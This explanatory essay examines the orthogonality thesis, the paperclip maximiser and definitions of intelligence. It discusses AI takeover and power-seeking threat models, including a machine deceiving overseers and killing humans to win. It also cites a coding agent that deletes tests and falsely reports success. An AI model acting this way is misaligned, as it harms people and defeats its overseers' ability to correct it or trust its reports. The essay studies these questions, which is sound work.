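# Does intelligence include sensible goals, common sense and ethics?

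## What is the disagreement about?

The disagreement is about whether a highly intelligent machine would also have sensible goals, a question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI) that bears on how dangerous advanced AI could be. Discussion usually starts from the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A common response is that anything so clever would see that the goal is stupid. Others hold that intelligence is skill at reaching goals, whatever they are, so a machine could be brilliant at making paperclips and never find a reason to stop.

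In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) described a superintelligence "whose sole goal is something completely arbitrary", such as making paperclips, and which would resist every attempt to alter that goal. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in designing the machine's goals, and it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It harms people without malice, by using up what they need to live. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, an entry in the wiki of the web forum LessWrong, the idea first appeared in a mailing-list message by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He has since explained that he had a different mistake in mind, in which the designers aim at some other goal and the machine's internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to people.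 Paperclips were chosen deliberately, because hardly anyone would build such a machine and because they carry none of the emotional weight of curing cancer or winning a war.

In the same paper, Bostrom held that a superintelligence would answer moral questions better than people do, so far as those questions have answers that reasoning can reach. He treated the machine's motivations as a separate matter, which its designers have to settle. So both sides can agree that the machine would understand every argument against making paperclips, and still disagree about whether it would stop making them.

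### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps to reach a final goal. *Orthogonality*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the difference with carpentry. One person learns it because she needs a table, and her neighbour learns it because he likes the work itself. If a shop offers a good, cheap table, the first person has a reason to stop doing carpentry, but her neighbour does not.

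Criticism also works differently in the two cases. The person who needs a table may be wrong that carpentry is a good way to get one, and a cleverer person would notice. It is much harder to say what the neighbour has failed to notice. When people call a goal stupid, they often mean that it does not serve what the person really wants. In the example, paperclips are a final goal, so there is nothing further for them to serve. The wiki entry answers the charge of "super-stupidity" along these lines. It would be stupid for humans to fill the world with paperclips, because they would lose life, love and variety, which they value. The machine values none of these, so by its own standards it loses nothing. This reply shows that the machine need not have made an error about means. It does not settle whether a final goal can be irrational in itself, on which philosophers are divided.

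### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the example into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with almost any degree of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. He pictured a graph with intelligence and final goals on orthogonal axes (axes at right angles), where each point stands for a possible agent. One point is a superintelligence that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another is a superintelligence that calculates digits of pi for ever. He used "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, while some of his critics use the word to mean much more.

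He argues partly by warning against judging all minds by human ones. Human minds are a small group, very similar to one another, among the minds that could exist. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, because it too would have evolved, but a machine need not care about any of these. This is a good reason to doubt that clever machines would find paperclips boring just because clever people do, but it doesn't show that every other combination of intelligence and goals is possible.

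*Orthogonality* gives a more direct argument. Imagine a competent person who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed her family. She works out how to make a great many of them, and she keeps going even when she finds the cubes dull. In another mind, the same planning ability could direct action without any further motive, such as earning wages or feeding a family. That mind would be as good at making cubes as she is, and the cubes would be its final goal. The argument's strength is that a search for means works the same way wherever the goal comes from. Its weakness is that it assumes the planning ability could exist in such a mind. The seller's ability developed in a person who cares about many things, and someone who doubts that it could exist without any of those concerns will not accept the assumption.

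Bostrom qualified the orthogonality thesis in three ways. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex goals, because they take up memory, and because a system only "has" a goal if the goal is connected to the way it makes decisions, which takes processing power. An agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Neither qualification rules out the paperclip maximiser, whose goal is simple and whose intelligence helps it get more paperclips. The third qualification, in a footnote, is more important. The thesis is about what is logically possible, and does not imply that anyone who knew how to build a superintelligence could easily give it a goal of their choosing, whether an arbitrary one or one that respects human beings. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom asserts that a machine with a simple goal like counting sand would be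 easier to create than one with human-like values, but this is a claim about engineering that does not follow from the orthogonality thesis.

### Four claims in one response

Someone who says that a superintelligence would never devote itself to paperclips may mean any of the following:

1. A machine that did so would not deserve the name intelligent.
2. The machine would reconsider its goal and drop it.
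3. The machine could not have become intelligent without acquiring better values on the way.
4. Nobody would build such a machine, or, having built it, let it loose.

People often shift from one of these claims to another in conversation, but a person can accept any of them and reject the rest.

The claim about the name concerns what the concept of intelligence includes. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) sets out and rejects one version, in which a truly intelligent agent looks further ahead, considers the parties its actions affect and avoids irreversible loss. Whether intelligence includes all this depends on how people use the word and which concept is most useful in psychology and computer science. No test of a machine's behaviour could settle the question, since two people might agree on everything the machine does and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent. For the same reason,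 establishing the claim would offer little reassurance about what machines might do. As Bostrom pointed out, a system may fall short of demanding standards of rationality and still be very powerful. A machine that could outplan every government in order to make paperclips would be dangerous even if "intelligent" were the wrong word for it.

The prediction that the machine would change its mind is a claim about how reflection affects an agent. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a forum essay, argues that a mind ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would conclude that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goal accordingly. The argument assumes moral realism, the view that some moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants, and the essay gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of about 50%. Opponents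 reply that an agent normally has reason to protect its current final goals from change, since it will achieve less of them if it comes to want something else. Assessing the prediction requires an account of what inside the agent would move it from the old goal to the new one, and ideally observations of agents that have examined their own goals.

A machine that never revises its goals might still have decent ones, because the process that made it intelligent also gave it those goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes this argument and calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic". It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs, so evolved intelligence comes with values. The relevant evidence is how animals and children become intelligent, and whether training an AI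 system is similar in relevant ways. Even if the biology is right, the argument has two gaps. Machines do not have to develop as organisms did, and an intelligence with values may not have kind ones, since what a crocodile learns also depends on what it needs.

The claim that nobody would build a paperclip maximiser is about people: what AI developers want, how well their methods work, and whether they could spot a bad goal before release. *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers*, another forum essay, comes close to this claim when it predicts that no such machine would arise spontaneously from ordinary research on intelligence. In both versions of the story, the machine is built although nobody wants it. Bostrom's designers make a mistake, and in Yudkowsky's version the goal emerges without anyone asking for it. So although surely no company wants a paperclip maximiser,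 the claim has to be that developers would avoid such mistakes or catch them in time. Even *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which is critical of the catastrophic scenarios, counts detecting bad goals as a difficulty, because an agent that has them may have an incentive to deceive the people looking for them.

### Possible and likely

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds could exist, so evidence that paperclip maximisers are improbable doesn't refute it. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum essay from 2026, separates two claims. Logical orthogonality is the claim that a genius that wants only paperclips is possible. Empirical orthogonality is the claim that realistic training, self-modification and competition would plausibly produce such a mind. The essay accepts the first claim and denies the second, arguing that agents which pursue intelligence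 and keep their options open will tend to defeat agents that hold on to a crude goal through every change in their understanding of the world. It also lists findings that would count against its position on the empirical claim but would have no bearing on the logical one. One is that increasingly capable models go on pursuing exactly what their training rewarded, however much their picture of the world changes. Another is that agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beat more open-ended ones in complex environments.

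Writers on both sides don't clearly separate what is possible from what is likely. Despite its title, *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers* accepts that someone might design such a machine on purpose and claims only that one will "probably" not arise by itself. The wiki entry makes the opposite mistake. It begins with a thought experiment about a mind that could exist, which isn't enough to support its conclusion that a general AI without specifically benevolent programming will be almost as dangerous as a malevolent one.

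The word "orthogonal" makes matters worse, because many people who know it from statistics take it to mean "uncorrelated". On that reading, you would learn nothing about a machine's goals by learning how intelligent it is. Combined with the claim that only a tiny fraction of conceivable goals are compatible with human survival, this makes disaster look almost certain, but only if a machine's goal is a random draw from all conceivable goals. Most letters arrive, even though nearly every address in the world would be wrong for them, because the people who write the addresses are trying to get them right. Bostrom proposed predicting a machine's goals from what its designers want and how competent they are, or, for a machine copied from a human brain, from the motives of the original. It is fair to ask how well designers will succeed in giving a machine the goals they intend, but we can't work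 that out from the number of possible goals.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) reconstructs a prominent argument that AI is dangerous. The argument starts from the premise that power is useful for a very wide range of final goals. For example, an agent that survives, holds resources and has information can make more paperclips or cure more diseases. The argument infers that agents tend to seek power by default. Its other two premises are that developers cannot be very confident, before they release an agent, that they have removed this tendency, and that a power-seeking agent with superhuman abilities would put humanity at risk of catastrophe.

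Orthogonality plays a modest role in supporting the middle premise. It rules out the objection that such an intelligent agent is bound to care about human welfare, but it doesn't show that the premise is probable. For that, the argument relies on a further claim, which Tarsney calls alignment difficulty, that it is hard to give an agent the values we want it to have, or at least hard to be sure we have done so. He thinks it is unclear whether this is true.

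*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* challenges the same point. The paper accepts that AI systems sometimes pick up goals their developers did not intend. A simple agent in a game with keys and chests, for instance, may learn to collect keys for their own sake and neglect the chests. But the paper argues that no known case comes anywhere near the degree of error a catastrophe would require, and that many involve very simple systems. It is fair to ask for evidence, though the absence of catastrophic errors so far is weaker evidence about machines more capable than today's.

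How likely a serious mistake must be depends on the argument's conclusion. Developers should be careful if intelligence does not guarantee sensible goals, common sense or ethics, and the chance of a serious mistake is more than negligible. Concluding that disaster is the expected outcome requires knowing how training shapes goals and how often training goes wrong.

### Why the answer matters

If intelligence guaranteed good goals, making a machine more capable would also make it safer, and separate work on its goals would be unnecessary. Without that guarantee, greater intelligence makes an agent better at pursuing whatever goal it already has, so a flaw in the goal does more damage as the agent improves. If more intelligent machines merely tended to have better goals, the risk would be lower, but developers still couldn't assume that a particular machine was safe.

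For intelligence to make machines safe, it would have to do more than rule out silly goals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts that a superintelligence would lose interest in paperclips and pursue intelligence itself, but adds that it "might still be dangerous, cold, and utterly indifferent to whether we survive". Machines would also have to develop good goals early enough. According to the wiki entry, a machine that only just counted as generally intelligent might take control using a fairly narrow trick, and the 2026 essay attributes most of the near-term danger to crude but powerful systems with access to laboratories, computer networks and money. If machines become able to do great harm before they become wise enough not to, each gain in capability before they reach that wisdom adds to the danger, even if a true superintelligence would be harmless.

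## Does the definition of general intelligence include choosing goals, common sense or ethics?

Anyone who refuses to call a paperclip maximiser intelligent is relying on one of many definitions of intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet (2019) notes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that when two dozen prominent psychologists tried to define the word in the 1980s, they all gave somewhat different answers.

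The dispute about paperclips depends partly on whether a definition of intelligence includes the choice of final goals, common sense or ethics. If it includes the choice of final goals, an agent counts as less intelligent for pursuing something worthless. Common sense is everyday knowledge of how things and people work, including what a person means by a request. Ethics involves both moral understanding, which is the ability to tell what morality requires and to reason about it, and moral motivation, which is being moved to act by one's judgement of what morality requires. A definition could include moral understanding but leave out moral motivation.

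The main definitions that AI researchers use include common sense to varying degrees, and one of them includes a little moral understanding. None includes the choice of final goals or moral motivation. Some older and broader ideas include these, but the people who proposed them mostly called what they were describing wisdom.

### Universal intelligence

The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) give the most abstract definition in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected definitions from psychologists and summarized them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Many of these definitions mention success, which implies a goal, but don't specify the goal because people want different things. Legg and Hutter's mathematical version doesn't specify it either.

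In that version, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and it keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one head. With biased coins, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Universal intelligence adds up how well an agent does across all environments:

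Υ(π) = Σ over μ of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ,π)

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- Σ is a sum over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
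- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is roughly the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for most.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only two environments, a coin game with a complexity of one bit and a weight of 0.5, and a maze with a complexity of two bits and a weight of 0.25. (Real programs would be much longer.) Agent A scores 0.9 in the coin game and 0.4 in the maze, and agent B scores 0.6 and 0.8.

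A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55

B: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50

Because the coin game counts double, A is more intelligent by this measure, even though B collects more reward in total. If the coin game and the maze counted equally, B would rank higher, so the choice of weights can decide the ranking. Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

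The calculation doesn't depend on what the reward is for. Suppose the maze gives a reward for every paperclip the agent finds. If it instead gave the same rewards for finding lost children, and its program were the same length, A and B would need the same skills and get the same totals. Now add agent C, which is as capable as A but refuses to take part in the maze because it discovers that the rewards are for leading people into a pit. It scores 0.9 in the coin game and 0 in the maze, for a total of 0.45, which makes it the least intelligent of the three by this measure. So the measure doesn't test an agent's choice of goals, and it gives an agent that rejects a goal on moral grounds a lower score than an equally capable one that pursues it.

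Legg and Hutter had practical reasons for taking the goal from outside the agent. Building a goal into each agent would limit it to that one goal. Explaining the goal in words would work only for agents that understand language well, and it doesn't work very well even for cats and dogs. Rewards work for almost anything, which is why people train animals with them. They also concluded that the framework would become meaningless if the agent controlled its own rewards, because the perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward for ever. They suggest drug-taking as the human analogy. They concede that human rewards, such as the absence of pain, arise inside the person, and that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system alongside the agent and the environment. Even in that model, the measure would not cover the goal.

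When critics asked them about consciousness, emotion and love, they replied that such things are relevant only if they measurably affect performance in some environment. By that standard, moral understanding would raise an agent's score only where it earned rewards, for example in a game where other players cooperate only with agents they trust.

Common sense also counts only where it earns rewards, and it may not count for much. An agent that doesn't know that glass breaks will do badly in any environment where this matters. But a realistic household, with its objects, people and customs, presumably takes a very long program to describe, so its weight would be tiny. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, similarly has very low universal intelligence because it can only play chess, which is complex enough to have a small weight. Legg and Hutter don't know how humans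 would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses. If people could score poorly, the measure doesn't capture general intelligence in the ordinary sense, which is ability across the whole range of tasks that humans can do.

### Learning new skills

Chollet rejects a universal scale of intelligence. He argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at fitting flat shapes together, worse at doing it in three dimensions and effectively unable to do it in four. They easily find short routes between points, but do worse than a very crude rule of thumb at finding the longest route. He proposes measuring machines on tasks that matter to humans, because these are the only tasks people can assess.

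He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. We can infer that a human chess master is intelligent because the master had to learn the game, but we can't infer the same about a chess program.

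In Chollet's formal definition, too, the goal comes from outside the system. Each task includes a function that scores responses, and the system must produce a program that scores well. By this definition, a machine that learned to make excellent paperclips after very little practice would have shown intelligence, whether or not anyone needed paperclips. Chollet says the value of one range of tasks relative to another is "entirely subjective".

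Chollet argues that a fair test of intelligence should assume the basic knowledge that humans have from birth. Following a theory in developmental psychology, he includes knowledge of objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and simple geometry. For example, someone who sees one shape following another may infer that the first is chasing the second and that the second is running away. This is a rudimentary form of common sense, but the test assumes it and so doesn't measure how much of it a system has. Chollet excludes everything people learn later, including language and the concept of a cat, so that nobody can get a better score just by having learned more. This also rules out learned common sense, such as knowing how to behave at a funeral.

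These exclusions make comparisons fairer, and Chollet says that other definitions may be valid for other purposes. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his work, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. That doubt seems right. People who say that an intelligent machine would recognize that a goal is silly probably mean this broader notion of intelligence. Chollet's definition deliberately excludes most of that notion, so it doesn't support their view.

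### Tests of artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine with general intelligence, though developers disagree about what would qualify. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The definition is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. The paper lists ten areas worth 10% each, including general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and several kinds of memory, and a score of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

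Common sense makes up 2% of the total, as part of general knowledge. Sample questions ask what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete, and whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want, makes up another 2%. In one question, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, and the machine has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. Other social abilities are counted under different headings, such as recognising emotions in faces under vision and remembering a user's preferences under memory.

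The definition even includes some ethics. One sample question under common sense is whether people would typically be angry to find out that someone had burned children for fun. To earn the 2% for common sense, a system must also score more than 80% on an existing test of everyday moral judgements. Since AGI requires 100%, a machine that failed this test would not, strictly speaking, be an AGI.

The question about burning children asks how people would react, and a machine could answer it correctly without caring about children. It tests basic moral understanding but not moral motivation. It also seems to be one of the easier parts of the definition to satisfy, since GPT-4 earned the full 2% for common sense while scoring nothing for reasoning. Passing the moral test therefore can't show deep reflection about what is worth doing.

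No part of the score covers choosing final goals. Planning makes up 1% of the score, and Hendrycks and colleagues define it as devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal. In the sample problem, the machine must plan a trip to London, Bucharest and Reykjavik that includes meeting a friend. It gets credit for a workable itinerary and isn't asked whether the trip is a good idea. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, notes that this one excludes autonomous agency but doesn't state whether performing well when prompted is enough. If it is, a machine with no final goals of its own could qualify as an AGI by answering questions.

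Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, also divide general intelligence into ten faculties and propose comparing machines with people on them. According to the training company Enterprise DNA, the faculties are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), executive functions, problem-solving and social cognition. Social cognition is therefore a separate faculty, but common sense and ethics are not. Psychologists use "executive functions" for abilities such as planning, resisting impulses and switching between tasks. These help people stick to a goal, whether it is good or bad.

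The framework might still come to include more ethics than the names suggest. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced it in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Google DeepMind was also launching a public contest to build the tests. A test of social cognition could cover only how well a machine infers what someone is thinking, or it could also cover how to treat that person fairly. But a machine could answer questions about fairness correctly and still treat people unfairly.

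### Definitions of human intelligence

Psychologists have given common sense more prominence. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, held that the most important faculty in intelligence was judgement, "otherwise called good sense, practical sense", as Legg and Hutter quote him. His test had thirty short tasks based on everyday problems, such as counting coins and naming parts of the body.

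The nearest thing to an official definition of intelligence is probably a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson published in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994, signed by 52 researchers. It describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning from experience. It also says that intelligence is more than book learning and includes "catching on" and working out what to do. This definition covers much of common sense but not values, and the planning it mentions could serve any goal. Keith Stanovich, another psychologist, treats rationality as separate from intelligence and says IQ tests largely fail to measure it.

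Robert Sternberg, who thinks conventional tests are too narrow, proposed "successful intelligence". In a 2003 interview that Legg and Hutter quote, he defined it as skill at getting what you want out of life, whatever that may be, within your own society and culture. The goal might be to get good grades, become an actress or play basketball. This definition recognises more kinds of success than Gottfredson's, but it is just as neutral about goals. A paperclip maximiser would easily meet it, apart from the condition about society and culture.

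Howard Gardner argued that people have several separate intelligences, including linguistic, musical, spatial and interpersonal intelligence. In *Intelligence Reframed* (1999), he considered adding a moral intelligence and decided against it. He defined an intelligence as a capacity for handling a certain kind of information, which people can put to good or bad use, as the poet Goethe and the Nazi propagandist Goebbels did with their remarkable command of German. Gardner thought that calling someone moral describes their character, their will and how they use their abilities, rather than a further ability. He was also reluctant to turn a judgement about which values are right into a claim about how well a mind works.

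Part of this argument depends on Gardner's definition. If an intelligence is by definition a neutral capacity, morality isn't one. But the comparison of Goethe and Goebbels doesn't depend on that definition, and it shows that people with very different aims can have great skill with language. Interpersonal intelligence is perhaps a better example here, because it is so close to ethics. A swindler needs much the same understanding of a victim that a nurse needs to comfort a frightened patient.

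### Cleverness and wisdom

Aristotle similarly distinguished cleverness from practical wisdom in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. He considered it praiseworthy when the goal is noble and mere villainy when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a good character, because virtue makes a person aim at the right things.

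Practical wisdom also includes common sense. Aristotle observed that young people can excel at geometry and mathematics but do not seem to become practically wise, because that requires experience of particular situations. He also distinguished practical wisdom, which directs action, from a kind of understanding that involves only judgment. Someone who could lecture perfectly on generosity but never gave anything away would lack practical wisdom.

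In Aristotle's terms, a paperclip maximiser is clever but lacks practical wisdom. People who say that it isn't *really* intelligent may be using "intelligent" to mean something like practically wise, which is reasonable. But Aristotle would not have expected greater cleverness to bring practical wisdom. He thought people acquire virtues of character by practising them from an early age, and that vice distorts a person's view of what is worth pursuing. On his account, greater cleverness would make a bad person better at achieving bad goals.

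Sternberg eventually included values too. In his 1998 theory of wisdom, wise people use their knowledge and abilities to serve a common good, balancing their own interests against those of other people and larger groups, in the short and long term. People can still be intelligent but unwise under this theory. In *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021), he went further and argued that intelligence itself should help people to adapt and to improve the world, and that conventional tests fail to measure this ability. He was concerned with which abilities schools and universities select for and reward. They may have good reasons to reward wisdom, but those reasons don't help us predict whether a machine built to have the conventional abilities will also be wise.

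*Architectural Wisdom* applies the distinction to machines, describing intelligence as accepting a goal and pursuing it efficiently, and wisdom as questioning whether the goal should be pursued at all. Its example is a programming agent told to clean up a collection of code. The agent deletes the tests that would reveal errors, removes inconvenient files and reports success. The paper also observes that most working definitions of AGI cover what a machine can do and leave its goals open, which fits the definitions from Hendrycks and Google DeepMind.

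The paper's arguments for the distinction are weaker than the distinction itself. One is that pursuing a fixed goal harder won't give an agent the authority to question it. Someone who thinks that intelligence includes questioning goals would reply that this describes an agent of limited intelligence. Another argument relies on the orthogonality thesis, which such a person also rejects. As evidence, the paper points out that language models have become far more capable in three years, yet still flatter their users and make things up. But making things up is a failure of accuracy, so it is better evidence that progress in AI is uneven than that wisdom is separate from intelligence. The paper concedes that the boundary isn't sharp, and that smarter systems do on average take better account of the long term and of the people they affect.

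The table shows what each definition includes. Sternberg and Aristotle each have two rows because they described both an ability that can serve any goal and a form of wisdom that can serve only certain goals.

| Definition | Choosing final goals | Common sense | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | No, the environment sets the reward | Only where it earns reward | Only where it earns reward |
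| Efficiency in acquiring skills (Chollet) | No, the task includes the scoring | Assumes the inborn part, excludes the rest | No |
| Abilities of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No | Yes, 2%, with another 2% for theory of mind | Everyday moral judgements, within the 2% for common sense |
| Ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | No separate faculty | Partly, through social cognition | No separate faculty |
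| General mental capability (Gottfredson) | No | Yes | No |
| Successful intelligence (Sternberg, 2003 interview) | No, the person's own goals set the standard | Yes, as practical ability | No |
| Wisdom (Sternberg) | Yes, through the common good | Yes | Yes |
| Multiple intelligences (Gardner) | No, though self-knowledge may help | Partly, through interpersonal intelligence | No |
| Cleverness (Aristotle) | No | As far as the goal requires | No |
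| Practical wisdom (Aristotle) | Yes, together with virtue | Yes, through experience | Yes, including motivation |

### What a definition can settle

A paperclip maximiser would behave the same way even if we refused to call it intelligent because it lacks Aristotle's practical wisdom. Bostrom used "intelligence" in the narrow sense of skill at finding means to whatever goals an agent has (instrumental intelligence) because he wanted to work out what different kinds of systems would do. Hendrycks and colleagues also separate the question of whether an AI counts as AGI from the question of whether it is dangerous. They list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can create pathogens capable of causing a pandemic and one that can acquire resources and defend its own existence. A machine that couldn't follow a film, for example, could fall short of their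 definition of AGI and still be very dangerous.

A broad definition does affect which arguments work, though. Someone might argue that a general intelligence would have good goals by definition, that companies are close to building one, and that we can therefore expect machines with good goals. The evidence that companies are close comes from tests like those of Hendrycks and colleagues, which don't assess a machine's goals. If the definition includes good goals, a high score on these tests no longer shows that general intelligence is near, so the argument works only if "general intelligence" changes its meaning partway through.

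The argument for danger can go wrong in the same way. It may start with a machine that matches or exceeds humans at everything, and can therefore outwit anyone who tries to stop it. It may then treat intelligence as only skill at finding ways to reach a goal, so that the machine could have any goal. But humans can also ask whether a goal is worth having. If the machine can do everything humans can, it can ask that too, and anyone making the argument has to explain why it would keep its goal anyway. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the case for AI risk relies on two meanings of intelligence in this way.

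One way to avoid the problem is to list the abilities that the danger requires without using the word "intelligence". To take control against human opposition, a machine would probably have to plan far ahead, find weaknesses in computer systems and persuade or deceive people. It could perhaps do all this without ever examining its final goal, but it would almost certainly need common sense. Deceiving people well would also take some moral understanding, since the machine would need to predict what would make them suspicious, grateful or angry. So the dangerous machine in this argument would know enough about human values to pass the test about burning children and many harder ones. Anyone making the argument has to show that the machine might understand these values and still not care about them.

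## If an agent can reflect on its goals, will it revise an absurd one?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a machine with general intelligence could question its own goals, and that this undermines the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity. Their critics agree that such a machine could examine its final goal but doubt it would have any reason to change it.

### Two meanings of intelligence

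Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the usual argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They call the first premise the singularity claim and the second the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means general intelligence in the singularity claim and instrumental intelligence in the orthogonality thesis. In the singularity claim, people imagine losing control to something like a greatly improved human mind. An agent with only instrumental intelligence, as they use the term, doesn't reflect on its goal.

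If "intelligence" changes its meaning during the argument, the argument is invalid, so its premises could be true and its conclusion false. Müller and Cannon find it plausible that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, but they reply that this doesn't make the argument valid, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only one part of a general intelligence. The machine's planning ability might serve any goal while its ability to question goals ruled some of them out.

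Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis says that an agent with all human abilities could have any goal. They find this hard to believe, because someone brought up to count grains of sand could think it over and stop. A defender of the thesis would have to say that intelligent agents cannot or do not reflect on their goals, that they never revise them, or that they don't act on the revised goals. Müller and Cannon answer that humans sometimes do all three.

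The orthogonality thesis is only about which agents are possible, so the fact that some intelligent agents change their goals doesn't refute it, just as people who give up smoking don't refute the claim that a person could smoke for life. Humans show that a general intelligence can revise its goals, but Müller and Cannon's argument works only if a general intelligence would revise them.

In their other attempt, they take both premises to be about instrumental intelligence. The orthogonality thesis then holds, but they doubt that the machine would escape human control. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is already better than any human player, and it threatens nobody. A chess program has no information about the world outside the board. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagined a more dangerous chess computer, which works out that it would win more often with more computing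 power and a secure supply of electricity. It might even conclude that killing all humans is the safest way to win.

Omohundro's chess computer now takes more than the board into account. Müller and Cannon call what an agent treats as relevant its "frame", after the frame problem in AI. They consider the ability to move between narrower and wider frames a feature of general intelligence. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win.

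Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out his orders and stay alive, but he doesn't decide what the problem is. The general has to keep redefining the problem as the battle changes, and she may choose to lose a battle to win the war. In their view, a machine that could take over the world would have to think like the general. They think it would be arbitrary for a machine that can work out what is relevant to stop before realising that its own goals need examining.

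However, the example supports only a weaker conclusion. The general gives up the battle, an instrumental goal, for the sake of winning the war. She can redefine the problem repeatedly and still want to win. She might also conclude that the war is unjust and resign her command, but nothing in the example suggests that being good at the first kind of rethinking leads to the second.

### The thoughts of a Go player

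Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo that wants only to win at Go. They list thoughts that people who worry about AI expect it to have and thoughts that those people seem to assume it won't have. The table paraphrases some of them.

| "Accessible" to the machine | "Not accessible" to the machine |
|---|---|
| I can win by bribing the human, so I will rob a bank. | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
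| I can't win if someone turns me off. | Some things are more important than my winning at Go. |
| The more I dominate the world, the better my chances. | World domination may cause suffering and violate rights. |
| I should kill all humans, because that would improve my chances. | Killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. |

Nobody needs to make the strange assumption that a machine clever enough to plan world domination couldn't work out that people would suffer. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that "accessible" can mean two things. A thought is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that the thought is true. All the thoughts in the table are weakly accessible to a superintelligence,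 because humans can consider them and a superintelligence can consider whatever we can.

Greater intelligence can make a thought less accessible in the strong sense. A clever agent is less likely than a stupid one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. Häggström argues that the same may apply to the claim that killing all humans has negative utility. If "utility" means games of Go won, and killing everyone leaves that number unchanged, then the killing has exactly zero utility, and a machine that reasons well will reject the claim.

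This takes "killing everyone is bad" to mean that it would make the machine lose at Go. That is an odd reading, and a superintelligence would know that people don't mean this. Häggström also considers other readings, such as that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments or that it reduces the total of pleasure minus suffering. He expects the machine to agree with these claims and carry on, because it cares about Go. This is a better answer to the charge of arbitrariness. It allows the machine to have any of these thoughts, though only thoughts about how to win affect what it does.

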